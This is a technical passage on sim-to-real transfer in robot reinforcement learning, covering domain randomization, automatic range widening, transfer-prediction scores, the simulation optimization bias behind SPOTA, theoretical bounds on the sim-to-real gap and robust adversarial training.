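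The unrandomized policy succeeded in half of the randomized simulations but never on the real arm. It may have relied on an artifact that all the simulations shared. Poor calibration could also explain the result, if the real arm was far from the simulator's defaults on several parameters at once.

Peng and colleagues also retrained the LSTM policy with one kind of randomization removed at a time. On the real arm, success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between commands and 25% without sensor noise. The two largest drops came from perfectly regular timing and perfect sensors, which recalls the Khepera controller that turned exactly ninety degrees because its simulator was perfectly repeatable. These two policies may likewise have learned to exploit a precision that no real robot has. Or they may have failed because they had no practice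 with late commands or noisy readings. The success rates don't show which explanation is right.

The full policy still succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of chips attached to the bottom of the puck, a change absent from the simulation. The packet reduced the puck's friction and changed how it touched the table.

### A block in a robot hand

Turning an object in the fingers involves far more contact than pushing a puck. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers driven by motors that pull tendons. The hand had to turn a block to one given orientation after another. The researchers counted consecutive successes until the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or reached 50 successes.

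The OpenAI researchers knew of several structural errors in their simulated hand. Its motors turned the joints directly, without tendons, and its fingertips did not deform like real rubber. They also withheld the hand's touch and joint-angle sensors from the policy, because they could not model the readings well. In Jakobi's terms, this was choosing a base set, since a policy cannot rely on simulated touch readings it never receives.

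Many of the random ranges were centered on measured values. The team recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand and adjusted the simulator until its joint angles matched. They then varied friction by up to 30% either way, masses by 50% and the block's dimensions by 5%. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its measured value, and motor strength from 0.75 to 1.5 times. They also slightly varied the joint limits and the direction and strength of gravity. The friction range was much narrower than the fiftyfold range in the puck experiment.

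Some real effects were missing from MuJoCo altogether, so the team wrote simple models of them:

- Backlash is slack in the tendons. When a motor reverses, the joint barely moves until the motor has taken up the slack. The amount of slack varied around a measured value.
- In each episode, every motor had a 50% chance of responding one step late, which is about 80 milliseconds.
- The physics time step was 8 milliseconds plus a random extra that averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds.
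- The tracking markers on the fingertips sometimes froze, as they did in the laboratory when the cameras lost them.
- Small random forces pushed the block.

*Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) describes two further effects in its simulations of the same hand. A "wind" effect modeled air flowing around the cube, and the cube sometimes froze in place to imitate getting stuck against part of the hand. The 2018 team had seen an object get stuck when its edge caught in a screw hole that was missing from their simulator.

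To find out which additions mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies and ran each ten times on the real hand, alternating between them in case the hand's condition changed.

| Training | Mean successes in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations and added effects | 18.8 | 13 |
| Without sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Without random physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| Without the added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
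| Without any of them | 1.1 | 0 |

Each row describes a single trained policy, and the results varied widely, with the best policy's ten trials ranging from 1 success to 50. Still, the drop from 13 to 2 is too large to attribute to chance. Sensor noise made little difference here because the motion-capture system was very precise. When cameras located the block instead, leaving noise out of training reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

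With full randomization, training took about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the performance in simulation that took 3 years without randomization. The same policy still did better in simulation than in reality, with a simulated median of 50 rotations in a row. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few. The researchers suggest this was because they had not randomized any parameters for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

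### Fewer exploits or better adaptation?

In both experiments, policies trained without randomization transferred less well or not at all, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit simulator artifacts. For instance, a policy might have learned a grip that works only if the fingertips can sink into the block.

But a policy can fail on hardware without exploiting a simulator artifact. A policy trained with only one block mass and one friction coefficient learns how hard to push that block. A real block that is slightly heavier or more slippery moves differently, and the hand drops it. Randomization helps because it trains the policy on blocks with many different masses and friction coefficients.

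The hand experiment added effects such as backlash to the simulator. Modeling backlash corrects a structural error, and the experiment also randomized its size. Removing the added effects therefore made the simulator both less realistic and less varied, so the ablation can't show which change made the policy perform worse.

The replay check that *Physical AI* recommends could help separate the explanations if the masses and friction stayed as they were in training. A policy tuned only to the wrong masses should pass, while one that depended on the time step or the contact settings should fail. Neither team reports such a test or a measurement of how far fingers and objects overlapped.

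### Ranges that widen by themselves

Choosing the ranges by hand took the OpenAI team months of trial and error on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this with *automatic domain randomization*, which starts from a single simulator with calibrated values and widens the ranges as the policy improves. It works like this:

1. Give every parameter a lower and an upper bound, both at first equal to its calibrated value.
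2. In some episodes, pick one parameter, set it to one of its bounds, and draw the others from their current ranges.
3. Once enough episodes have accumulated at that bound, average the policy's number of successes.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move the bound outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the bound back inward.

The researchers summarized the width of all $d$ ranges, with bounds $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$, in a single number:

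$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

OpenAI calls this measure the entropy. An increase of 0.7 means that the ranges, measured in the algorithm's own units, have roughly doubled in width on average.

For the block task, they compared this method with manually set ranges, running ten trials per policy on the real robot hand. The policies in the first four rows were trained with a quarter of the usual computing power, and the three automatic ones are snapshots of the same run.

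| Training | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 13.8 days | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
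| Automatic, best long run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two policies with 13.8 days of training differ only in how the training simulators were chosen. In simulation, the policy trained with hand-set ranges does slightly better, but on the real hand, the one trained with automatic ranges achieves five times as many successes. Testing in the same engine with randomized parameters therefore did not predict well how these policies would do on hardware.

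The baseline is less certain. OpenAI announced that performance on the real robot eventually doubled over the earlier method, a comparison with the 2018 mean of 18.8. But when Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy, with its network unchanged, on their updated setup, it scored only 4.0. Changes to the robot and the simulator had reduced its score by more than three quarters.

The team built the simulated Rubik's cube from 26 rigid pieces, which MuJoCo lets overlap slightly when something presses on them. Real cubes give a little under pressure, and the team found that the overlaps imitated this well enough that the model didn't need extra springs. Overlap is the standard example of a simulator artifact, but here it was a deliberate part of the model. It was present in every draw, though to varying degrees, because training also randomized the MuJoCo settings that control how soft contacts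 are. The physics time step also varied much more than in 2018. The randomization therefore included some of the solver settings that produce artifacts, which the puck experiment did not randomize.

A full scramble of the cube required 43 successful moves in a row. With manually set randomization ranges, the real robot hand averaged 1.8 moves. Setting the ranges automatically raised the average to 3.8 with the same amount of training. The best policy, trained for months, averaged 26.8 and completed the full scramble in 2 of 10 trials. Sensors inside the cube measured how far its faces had turned. When the policy had to rely on cameras for this too, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial completed the scramble.

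Automatic widening can leave an exploit in place. Suppose a grip works only because the fingertips sink into the cube, and it fails when friction is below some value. The algorithm lowers the friction bound until the policy starts to fail there, then raises it again. The policy trains on episodes at the bound, so it may find a grip that doesn't depend on the sinking. Otherwise, the ranges will settle where the exploit works. A bound that stays still for a long time might be a useful warning sign, although an ordinary physical limit would look the same.

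The method can also only widen the ranges of effects already in the simulator. The researchers acknowledged this and added disturbances generated by networks with random weights to stand in for the missing effects.

### How memory reveals the parameters

Engineers usually estimate a robot's friction or mass by measuring how it responds to known commands, a process called *system identification*. A policy with memory can do something similar while it works. If it pushes a block and the block moves less than expected, the block is probably heavy or the surface rough. This result changes the network's memory, which changes its next commands. The policy needs no explicit instruction to estimate mass, because training rewards it for storing whatever helps it act well in the current simulator.

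Andrychowicz and colleagues found several signs of this in 2018. On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successes, against 3 and 3.5 for two policies without it, though the team ran these trials at different times. In simulation without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and well. Memory seems to have helped because the parameters varied, rather than because the task itself was too hard without it.

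Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the Rubik's cube. The average flip eventually took about 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds less than the first. When they erased the policy's memory mid-trial, the next flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they kept the memory but drew new physical parameters, the hand also became more likely to fail, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old ones.

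OpenAI also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of an episode but rose above 80% within seconds. For the mass of the Rubik's cube, accuracy reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass had less effect on how the hand turned it. Among the block policies, those trained with wider randomization ranges had more information in memory. Accuracy for cube size rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83% for the one with the widest.

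The same ability could preserve an exploit. If a grip that relies on overlapping bodies works only with large cubes, a policy that can recognize a large cube can use the grip only in those episodes, like the invented robot that tests the floor before choosing its gait. Given that robot's returns, an exploit that works in half of all draws, and testing that doesn't lower the return, a policy benefits from this strategy if it judges correctly in more than two thirds of cases. The networks that predicted cube size from a policy's memory were all more accurate than that. Cube size is only a stand-in here. Wider ranges should make exploits less reliable, but they also seem to produce policies that are better at telling which simulator they are in.

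None of these experiments showed a policy preserving an exploit in this way, and none tested for it. The 2019 results show that a policy can infer parameters and adjust to them, but a policy that uses no exploit should do that too. Researchers could test for switching by measuring how deeply the fingers and cube overlap in different parts of the randomization range, then erasing the policy's memory mid-episode. If deep overlap occurs mainly where it improves performance, and stops after the erasure until the policy has had time to identify the cube's parameters again, the policy is probably switching the exploit on and off based on the parameters it infers.

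### Predicting transfer from recordings

Running every candidate policy on a robot hand is slow and wears out the hand. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a score that predicts real performance from existing recordings. Alongside each policy they train a second network, $f$, on the same simulated episodes. Given the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, it assigns a probability to every possible change of state $\Delta s_t$. The researchers then show it a fixed set of $N$ steps recorded on the real hand and calculate how badly it predicts them:

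$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log f(\Delta s_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A lower score is better because it means that real motion resembles the simulated motion, which is all the network was trained on. Computing the score doesn't require running the policy on the robot. The recordings for the block task contained about 500 episodes.

The score predicted performance very well in simulation. The researchers tested a policy in nine kinds of simulator, with different parameter ranges and added effects, and its performance fell almost exactly in a straight line as the score got worse. They report a "coefficient of determination" of −0.99, but that coefficient can't be negative for a fitted line, so this is presumably the ordinary correlation.

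OpenAI tested policy snapshots from three training runs with automatic randomization on the real hand. In the first run, which had 20 episodes per snapshot, the score (lower is better) improved from 80.7 to 61.6 and then barely changed, ending at 59.4. Mean successes rose from 1.55 to 3.35 to 3.95, but only the first increase was statistically clear. The randomization ranges kept widening throughout, so their width predicted performance on the real hand less well than the score did. In another run, the score correctly predicted a late drop in performance, but the drop in mean successes, from 3.15 to 2.55, was well within chance.

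Results for older policies were more mixed. Three Rubik's cube policies with scores of 73.6, 68.0 and 67.2 averaged 3.8, 17.8 and 26.8 successes, so the score ranked them correctly. But two block policies with nearly identical scores, 59.5 and 59.4, averaged 16.5 and 30.7 successes. The score can separate bad policies from good ones but is less reliable for comparing good ones.

Zhang and colleagues present the score as a way to choose training setups and decide when to stop training. They do not claim that it detects exploits, and it is not well suited to that. An exploit takes the simulated hand into situations that cannot occur in reality, so the real recordings do not include them and the score does not measure the network's predictions there. The score might still reveal an exploit indirectly, because if a policy spends much of its training in impossible situations, the second network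 has fewer examples of realistic motion to learn from and may predict the recordings worse. The researchers did not test this, for example by scoring a policy with a known exploit.

### Narrow ranges around measured values

The 2019 work suggested that wider ranges were better. Some recent work on robot arms instead uses measurements to narrow the ranges. *PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that wide ranges include many simulators unlike the real world, which makes learning harder and policies overly cautious. The robot first pushes an object a short way while a camera films it. The push is then reproduced in a *differentiable* simulator, which lets the computer calculate how a small change in mass, inertia, friction or bounciness would change each predicted image. The computer adjusts these values until the predicted images match the video. The policy then trains in simulators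 whose parameters lie within 10% of the estimates.

The researchers tested this on two tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target position and orientation, and flipping a mug from its side to upside down. They ran each policy 20 times per task on the real arm.

| Training | Pushing, simulated target | Flipping, simulated target | Pushing, real arm | Flipping, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges, no measurement | 33% | 32% | 10% | 25% |
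| Measured values, no randomization | 92% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Measured values, varied by 10% | 97% | 83% | 75% | 65% |

Measurement accounts for most of the improvement. With randomization added, the real arm succeeded two more times at pushing and once more at flipping, which could easily be chance. The simulated test also favored measurement somewhat, because the researchers deliberately gave its target low friction to highlight the importance of identifying the physics.

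These numbers are compatible with the 89% that Peng and colleagues achieved with wide ranges and almost no calibration. Their puck was round and only had to reach a position, while the T-shaped block also had to end up in the right orientation. Their policy received the puck's position from a motion-capture system, whereas the newer policies worked from camera images. The wide-range policy in the new comparison did receive a history of recent states and actions, so it had some way to infer the parameters, but its training differed in other ways.

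Narrow ranges offer much less protection against exploits. If friction varies by only 10%, a contact gap of 1 millimeter varies between 0.9 and 1.1 millimeters, and a behavior that needs the gap will work in either nearly every draw or hardly any. If exploits had been the main reason policies failed on hardware, narrowing the ranges should have made transfer worse. Li and colleagues instead found that transfer improved greatly with measured values and narrower ranges. Wrong parameters therefore seem to have been the bigger problem, at least for these two tasks.

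## Balancing a ball and a pole: measuring overfitting to randomized simulators

Randomized training samples only some of the possible simulators, so a policy can overfit to the ones it was trained on. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) proposed a formula for this overfitting and based a training algorithm on it. They treat the inflated simulated score as a statistical bias, like that of an estimator.

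### The simulation optimization bias

Suppose training uses $n$ simulators with parameters $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$. It maximizes the average return on that sample,

$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

when the engineer really wants a high average over the whole family, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\theta,\xi)]$. The *simulation optimization bias* is the best score on a sample, averaged over all possible samples, minus the best score that any policy can reach on the whole family:

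$$b_n = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

To see why the bias is never negative, take the policy $\theta^\star$ that is best for the whole family. On any sample, the policy that is best for that sample scores at least as well as $\theta^\star$. The average score of $\theta^\star$ over all samples is its true score, so the first term is at least as large as the second. Because training chooses its policy after seeing the draws, part of that policy's score on them is due to luck.

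The bias shrinks or stays the same as $n$ increases. An average over $n+1$ simulators equals the average of $n+1$ smaller averages, each of which leaves out one simulator. A single policy used for all of these smaller samples can't score higher on average than the best policy for each one. The expected best score therefore falls or stays the same with each extra simulator, while the true optimum doesn't change.

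The invented walking robot illustrates this bias. Suppose the artifact works in half of all draws, so that the exploit averages 85, while a gait that doesn't use the artifact averages 100. With a single draw, the best training score is 130 if the artifact works and 100 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 115, a bias of 15. With five draws, the exploit scores higher only if the artifact works in at least four of them, and the bias drops to about 2.8.

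A related quantity, the *optimality gap*, applies to one particular policy $\theta^c$ and measures how far it falls short of the best one:

$$G(\theta^c) = \max_{\theta} J(\theta) - J(\theta^c)$$

Nobody can compute this gap exactly, because it involves infinitely many simulators. The estimate from a sample of simulators is $\hat G_n(\theta^c) = \max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta) - \hat J_n(\theta^c)$. For a policy chosen independently of the sample, this estimate is too high on average by exactly the simulation optimization bias. An upper bound on the estimated gap is therefore a cautious bound on the true gap.

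### A catapult on Mars or Venus

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a person strapped into a catapult, on Venus with probability 0.7 and on Mars otherwise. The person wants to fly as low as possible but can only choose how far to extend the spring, $\theta$, before learning which planet it is. The height of the flight is

$$h = \frac{k(\theta-x)^2}{2mg}$$

where $m$ is 1 kg, $k$ the stiffness of the spring, $x$ its pre-extension and $g$ gravity.

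| Planet | Gravity (m/s²) | Spring stiffness (N/m) | Pre-extension (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3.71 | 1000 | 0.5 |
| Venus | 8.87 | 3000 | 1.5 |

An extension of 1.5 meters keeps the person on the ground on Venus but launches them 135 meters up on Mars. Given these numbers, the best compromise is an extension of about 1.25 meters, with an expected height of 30.1 meters.

With one simulated planet, training always finds an extension that gives a height of zero. This simulated result is 30.1 meters better than anything achievable, and that difference is the bias. With two draws, the bias is 14.4 meters, because both draws are the same planet 58% of the time and training again finds a height of zero. With 30 draws, Muratore and colleagues put the bias at about 0.911 meters.

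They also compute the optimality gap of an imperfect policy, which they create by adding a random error to the extension. With 30 draws, the true gap is about 4.23 meters and the estimated gap is about 4.97 meters. Most of each gap comes from the added error rather than from having too few planets.

### How SPOTA decides when to stop

The algorithm, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), keeps training new policies on more and more simulators until the estimated gap is small enough. One round goes as follows:

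1. Draw some simulators, five in the first round, and train a *candidate* policy on them.
2. Draw a new, smaller set of simulators and continue training from the candidate to get a *reference* policy. Repeat this until there are 20 references, each with its own simulators.
3. In every reference's simulators, run the candidate and the reference from the same starting states with the same sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
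4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, look for another reference that does better in that simulator. If there is none, record zero.
5. Resample the recorded differences 1,000 times with replacement and calculate the mean each time. This procedure, the *bootstrap*, estimates how uncertain the original mean is.
6. Compute an upper bound on the gap. If it is below a chosen tolerance, keep the candidate. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again with a new candidate.

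The bound in the last step is

$$\bar G^U = 2\bar G - Q_\alpha\big[\bar G^B\big]$$

where $\bar G$ is the mean of the recorded differences and $Q_\alpha[\bar G^B]$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the resampled means fall. If the mean difference were 40 and 5% of the resampled means fell below 34, the bound would be 46. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the true gap lies below the bound with a probability of approximately 95%. The gap is an average over the family, so the policy may still lose much more than this in one unlucky simulator.

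Most of the computation goes into checking the policy. With the settings Muratore and colleagues chose, only about a fifth of the simulated training produces the candidate, and each round requires 21 training runs. They concede that training on all the samples would probably give a more robust policy, but it would leave no references for estimating the gap.

The check also depends on the quality of the references. All of them start from the candidate, and reinforcement learning finds local optima. If the candidate is stuck in a mediocre behavior and further training doesn't get the references out of it, the estimated gap will be small even if the candidate is far from optimal.

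### Trials on the ball and the pole

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines. In the Ball-Balancer, two motors tilt a plate to keep a ball at the center. In the Cart-Pole, a cart moves back and forth on a rail to keep a hinged pole upright.

The Ball-Balancer experiments randomized 21 parameters, including gravity, the ball's mass and radius, the efficiency of the motors and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds. The friction between ball and plate varied fortyfold. The experiments also varied the range of small voltages to which the motors do not respond, as a simple model of backlash. The Cart-Pole experiments randomized 13 parameters, with delays of up to 20 milliseconds.

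The comparison included policies trained with *EPOpt*'s worst-fraction method and policies trained with plain reinforcement learning on one simulator set to the manufacturer's parameter values (the *nominal* simulator). All policies were trained with sensor noise, so noise can't explain the differences between them. The networks were small and had no memory, so a policy could not identify its simulator and then switch behavior.

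On the real Ball-Balancer, each policy had 40 trials of 4 seconds, five from each of eight starting positions. The policy from nominal training failed in all but two trials. On the Cart-Pole, each policy had 10 trials of 8 seconds, and the nominally trained policy failed in every one, although it had solved the task in simulation. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies both transferred in most trials.

This is good evidence for randomization on these machines, but we can't conclude much from it about SPOTA's stopping rule. The comparison didn't include a policy trained on the plain average over many simulators without the rule, and *EPOpt*, which doesn't use the rule, also transferred.

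It is also unclear whether the nominal policies failed because of exploits. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the real Ball-Balancer's friction may have differed from the manufacturer's value, since the nominal policy was sensitive to friction in simulation. That would be an incorrect parameter rather than an artifact. On the Cart-Pole, all policies did worse than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from the model, such as a badly worn plastic gear. The randomized policies mostly worked despite this structural error, even though none of the simulators they were trained on included the missing effects.

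### Training on the worst draws

In simulation, SPOTA and *EPOpt* both kept working over a wider range of ball masses, friction values and delays than the nominal policy. *EPOpt* gave up some return at the nominal values to do better in difficult simulators, such as those with low friction. This trade-off follows from its objective, here with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

*EPOpt* measured this exchange on a simulated one-legged hopper in MuJoCo, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Each round of training drew 240 simulators and ran one episode in each. For the first 100 rounds the policy learned from all the episodes, because discarding good ones from the start made learning unstable. After that, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, only the worst 24 episodes in each round updated the policy.

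| Training | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 1323 | 414 |
| All draws ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3224 | 3461 | 1354 |
| Worst tenth ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 3063 | 3286 | 2848 |
| Worst twentieth ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 2889 | 2939 | 2633 |

A return above 2500 roughly means that the hopper moves forward for the whole episode without falling. Training on the worst tenth of episodes lowers the mean return by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile, raising it above 2500. Making the objective more pessimistic by training on only the worst twentieth makes every number in the table worse, perhaps because each update then has only 12 episodes to learn from.

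Another experiment kept the torso mass fixed at 6 during training and varied only the other parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. *EPOpt* presents this as robustness to unmodeled effects. The result is encouraging for parameters that an engineer forgets to randomize, but the hopper was trained and tested under the same MuJoCo contact rules, so the experiment could not show what happens when those rules are wrong.

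*EPOpt* also says that deep networks are "remarkably proficient at exploiting any systematic regularities in a simulator", and an artifact present in every draw is such a regularity.

### An artifact in every draw has no bias

If the invented robot's feet sink into the floor in every simulator, the exploit scores 130 on every sample and on the whole family, so the simulation optimization bias is zero even with a single draw. The exploit's optimality gap is also zero, while the honest gait's is 30. If the tolerance is below 30 and the reference policies have learned the exploit, SPOTA would accept the exploit and reject the honest gait for falling short of the best simulated policy.

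The formulas are correct, but they compare a sample of simulators with the distribution it came from, and neither includes the real system. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that SPOTA assumes the source distribution covers the target, and that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. The later review by Muratore and colleagues adds that a simulator remains an approximation even when its parameters have been identified very accurately. It also reports that when a policy was transferred between the physics engines Vortex and Bullet, in both directions, in earlier work, there were notable differences even for rigid bodies. Contact and friction models are among the usual causes.

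The 2019 simulators had few artifacts for a policy to exploit. Muratore and colleagues wrote down each machine's equations of motion and integrated them in steps of 2 milliseconds. These equations assume that the ball stays on the plate and the pole stays on its hinge, so nothing collides and no solver has to push overlapping bodies apart. The return was also capped, because each step earned at most 1 point for being close to the target. Like the puck-pushing task, the two balancing tasks test tolerance of wrong parameters much more than protection from artifacts.

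### Guarantees that place reality inside the family

The same assumption underlies the best-known mathematical account of why randomization works. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set $\mathcal U$ of decision problems that differ in their physics. The real system $\mathcal M^*$ is one of them, but nobody knows which. The *sim-to-real gap* of a policy $\pi$ is what it loses in reality compared with the best policy for the real system:

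$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal M^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}$$

where $V$ is the expected return over an episode of $H$ steps. Each step earns at most 1, so the gap can't exceed $H$. Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return over $\mathcal U$.

Their central argument supposes that $\mathcal U$ has $M$ members and that some policy loses at most $C$ in each, so its total loss is at most $MC$. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its total loss is no greater. Each loss is measured relative to the best policy for that simulator, so it can't be negative. The randomized policy therefore loses at most $MC$ in any one member, including the real one.

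Chen and colleagues construct policies with a small $C$. When every two members differ clearly somewhere, the policy first visits states where members behave differently, rules out those that don't match what it observes, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. Nearly all of its loss comes from identifying the right member, so the gap grows only like a power of $\log H$. When some members are almost indistinguishable, a different policy has a gap that grows roughly like $\sqrt H$, so its loss per step still approaches zero in long episodes. They also prove that no policy can do better than order $\sqrt H$ on every such family.

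These results suggest why memory helped OpenAI's robot hand, since a policy without memory can't identify the dynamics it faces. They assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. A walking robot that can't stand up after a fall violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues show that without it, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate.

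For ranges of continuous parameters, the number of simulators is infinite and the factor $M$ no longer makes sense. The bound instead becomes

$$\text{Gap} \le \frac{C}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon$$

where $\nu_\epsilon$ is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance $\epsilon$ of reality, and $L$ is how fast the policy's return changes with that distance. This version makes the cost of wide ranges visible. Suppose a simulator is close to reality only if each of the Ball-Balancer's 21 parameters falls in the right fifth of its distribution. Then $\nu_\epsilon$ is about two in a quadrillion, and the bound is useless. The Ball-Balancer policies transferred anyway, so the theory is far too pessimistic about such cases.

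If no simulator in the family is close to reality, $\nu_\epsilon$ is zero and there is no bound. This can happen when every simulator in the family has the same artifact, because reality lacks it. The theory does allow artifacts that only some of the simulators have. The policy would then identify reality as one of the simulators without the artifact and stop using the exploit, like the invented robot that tests the floor.

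Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that engineers usually calibrate the simulator before they randomize it, which ensures that the randomized parameters can cover real-world variability. One of their examples is OpenAI's robot hand, but its simulation had structural errors, such as missing tendons, so no parameter setting reproduced the real hand.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds on the sim-to-real gap known to its authors also require at least a finite set of actions, whereas the Cart-Pole's motor voltage can take any value in a range. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyze a classic problem with continuous commands, but only for systems with linear equations. They prove that with a suitable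 sampling distribution, the excess cost of randomized training shrinks as fast as possible as data accumulate. With little data, designing for the worst case does better.

### Bounds for a reality outside the family

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) loosens the assumption by allowing the target's parameters to differ from those used in training. The error in a policy's predicted return then grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two settings. This covers, for example, a floor more slippery than any in training, but the target is still a setting of the same simulator.

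Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, go further. They study randomization fitted to recordings of the real system and prove that, as data accumulate, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters. This main result again requires that true parameters exist, but an appendix drops the requirement. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real probabilities of the next state and those of the training simulator. It runs from 0 for identical physics to 1. Their proof gives

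$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \text{Gap}_{\text{train}}(\pi) + 2H^2\Delta$$

(The theorem itself has the looser factor $4H^2$.) The first term on the right is how far the policy falls short of the best one in its training simulator. The second is a penalty for wrong physics. Drawing more simulators from the same family can't remove the part of this penalty that comes from physics none of them gets right.

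This bound covers exploits because it holds however the simulator differs from reality, but it will rarely be small enough to be useful. The gap can't exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below $1/(2H)$, which is 0.00025 for an episode of 2,000 steps. If both systems are deterministic, $\Delta$ equals 1 as soon as their predicted next states differ, even by a micrometer.

According to Fickinger and colleagues, the penalty converges to the smallest error that the simulator family allows. This seems too optimistic when the recordings cover a narrow range of states. Fitting reduces the mismatch in states that the real system visited, whereas $\Delta$ is the largest mismatch anywhere. An exploit can take the simulated robot into states that no recording contains, such as having its feet below the floor, where there is no data to correct the physics.

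Even a small simulator error can make a policy unsafe. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the best policy under any training distribution over them breaks a safety limit on the real system. A safe action exists, but randomized training never selects it because the other action earns more in simulation. *PolySim* (2025) adds other physics engines to the training simulators and bounds the sim-to-real gap by the distance between reality and the nearest mixture of engines.

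## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Dynamics randomization requires an engineer to name the parameters that might be wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator can differ from reality. Their method, usually called RARL, leaves friction and mass at their standard values and trains an adversary that pushes the robot while the robot performs its task.

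RARL is based on the idea from control theory that an error in a model acts like an extra force on the system. For example, if the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, extra friction opposes the motion of the robot's feet. A policy that copes with every force the adversary can apply should then cope with the error too. If this holds for all errors, RARL could also help with shared artifacts, because the adversary can apply an opposing force whenever an artifact helps the policy, at any friction setting.

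### The game between the policy and the adversary

At every step, the policy that performs the task (the *protagonist*) and the adversary observe the same state $s_t$. The protagonist chooses motor commands $a^1_t$ and the adversary chooses forces $a^2_t$. The simulator computes the next state from both. The protagonist then receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, so whatever one gains the other loses. The protagonist's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ play the game

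$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for robots with continuous movements, so RARL alternates:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes, and update the protagonist several times to increase its return.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary several times to lower that return.
3. Repeat, for 500 rounds on most tasks.

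Both policies are small networks trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. The baseline is TRPO without an adversary.

The experiments used five simulated tasks in MuJoCo, and Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push in each.

| Task | Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it chooses per step |
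|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole hinged on a cart | Center of the pole | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid | Center of the body | 3 |
| Hopper | One leg | Foot | 2 |
| Walker2d | Two legs | Both feet | 4 |

The limit on the adversary's forces sets how pessimistic training is, much as the fraction $\epsilon$ does in *EPOpt*. With a limit of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training, and raising the limit corresponds to training on a worse fraction of outcomes. *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses a limit of 5 newtons for the hopper, the walker and the cheetah in its version of RARL. The hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 kilograms, so 5 newtons is about a seventh of the torso's weight.

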